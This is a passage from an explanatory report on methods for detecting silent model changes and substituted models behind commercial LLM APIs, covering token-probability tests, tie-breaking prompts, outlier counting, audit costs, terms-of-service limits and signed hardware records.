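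Answers can differ without being worse, and the gap between sets of answers was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on programming problems. Cai and colleagues note that ordinary differences in the software that runs a model can also trigger the test. The test can miss a provider that cheats only some of the time. In their experiments, it did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers.

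### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. This allowed Chauvin and colleagues to test a service by sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. They repeated this several times, averaged each token's probability, and checked whether the averages had shifted by more than chance would explain.

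Researchers compared this method with two others on small open models that they had deliberately altered. The detection score is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher difference rating than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing two sets of answers | 0.67 | $146 |
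| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The algebra questions and the token probabilities scored within each other's margin of error, but their costs differ enormously. Comparing answers did much worse here than in the earlier study, partly because many of the changes were tiny.

The same researchers then checked 189 commercial services hourly for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. They found none on the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 may have come from new hardware or software rather than a new model, because the method can't separate these causes. The method could also miss a change that only makes answers stop sooner, since the first token might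 stay the same.

Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a test that needs only the model's text output. They look for short prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that even at the lowest randomness setting the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A very small change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

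In laboratory tests, this method reached a detection score of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, where the company recorded that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. This match helps confirm that the method works outside the laboratory, but the other seven changes had no such confirmation.

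The method is less promising for the best-known chatbots. The researchers didn't test it on expensive models, and it failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token.

### Finding a substituted model

Fallback and secret substitution are harder for auditors to detect because honest companies also run the same model in different ways. They may vary the randomness, discourage repetition more or less strongly, or add their own system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this by running the claimed model on their own computers and measuring how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest company's settings tend to make all its answers somewhat more or less surprising, whereas a substitute model produces a few that stand out. The auditor adjusts for the overall shift and counts the remaining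 outliers.

One audit method tests whether a service has used a different model to answer some requests. Across 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests had no power under comparable conditions. But the method's power could be below 10% when the substitute was the previous release of the same model and answered only 5% of the requests. An audit cost less than 16 cents, plus a few minutes of computing.

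*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes how to calculate in advance the number of requests an audit needs, and how to estimate the share of requests that went to a known substitute model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial resellers of well-known models, and alleges deception only when a reseller's answers match a specific different model.

Mei and colleagues could use their method on Qwen and Gemma because anyone can download those models. Outsiders can't run closed models like GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.7 themselves, so they can only compare them with what the provider supplied earlier.

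### Changes aimed at a few users or topics

All of these methods assume that the provider treats the tester's requests like everyone else's. Retraining alters the weights, so even a prompt as simple as the letter "x" can reveal it. But a safeguard that operates only on requests about chip design won't change the response to that prompt.

A change that affects few requests is hard to detect with general testing. Anthropic estimated that the original Fable 5 safeguards affected 0.03% of requests. If such a change lowered success on those requests from 80% to 70%, a benchmark that resembles ordinary traffic would need about 2.8 billion tasks both before and after the change to detect it. Even if every affected answer failed, it would need about 44 million each time.

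A tester who knew the subject and had an affected account would be back to 290. But Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to have the safeguards from its first day, so there was no earlier version to compare it with. A researcher could have found that the model wrote poor training code, but not that it would have written better code without the safeguard.

Outsiders have a better chance of detecting worse service if a provider limits it to one country or price plan. They could give the same prompts to ordinary subscribers in two countries and compare the answers, instead of comparing answers from two dates. Everyone would need to use the same settings, because a different app or a saved preference could also change the answers. Individual users' records can help too, but in the log analysis of Claude Code, it was difficult to identify a cause because the user's own work was changing at the same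 time.

Testers may also worry that testing breaches the provider's terms. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of the nine developers it reviewed have terms that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere bans it fairly directly, while the other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have broader clauses about competing products that might cover it. The paper proposes legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight. This seems well justified, since a provider could otherwise promise to disclose changes while forbidding customers to check whether it does.

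### What inside access adds

An auditor inside the company doesn't need most of the statistics. They can read the routing rules, count how many requests a safeguard affected, and run the same 290 tasks with the safeguard on and off. They can also compare the company's internal records with its public change log. If the records show 40 deliberate changes in March and the log lists 37, the log is missing three of them.

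Outside testing is still necessary when auditors have inside access, because outsiders see what customers receive, including faults the company doesn't know about. Chauvin and colleagues note that in 2025, infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. An auditor who read only the intended settings would also have missed them.

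An audit can also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from several providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under the same name a year later. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect was about a fifth smaller. A company relying on the original result could not have learned from it that the model had changed.

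Ideally, customers could confirm that the model answering them is the one the auditor examined. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer among the nine that makes this possible. They point out that Replicate, which runs other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any alteration would change the code. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

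Special hardware can reduce the customer's need to trust the provider. Some chips can run a model in a protected area and produce a signed record of exactly which software and weights they used. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small model handling 64 requests at once, total output fell by less than 3%, though the first word of each answer took about 16% longer to arrive. The customer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. The record would also have to cover the system prompt, the routing rules and any steering.
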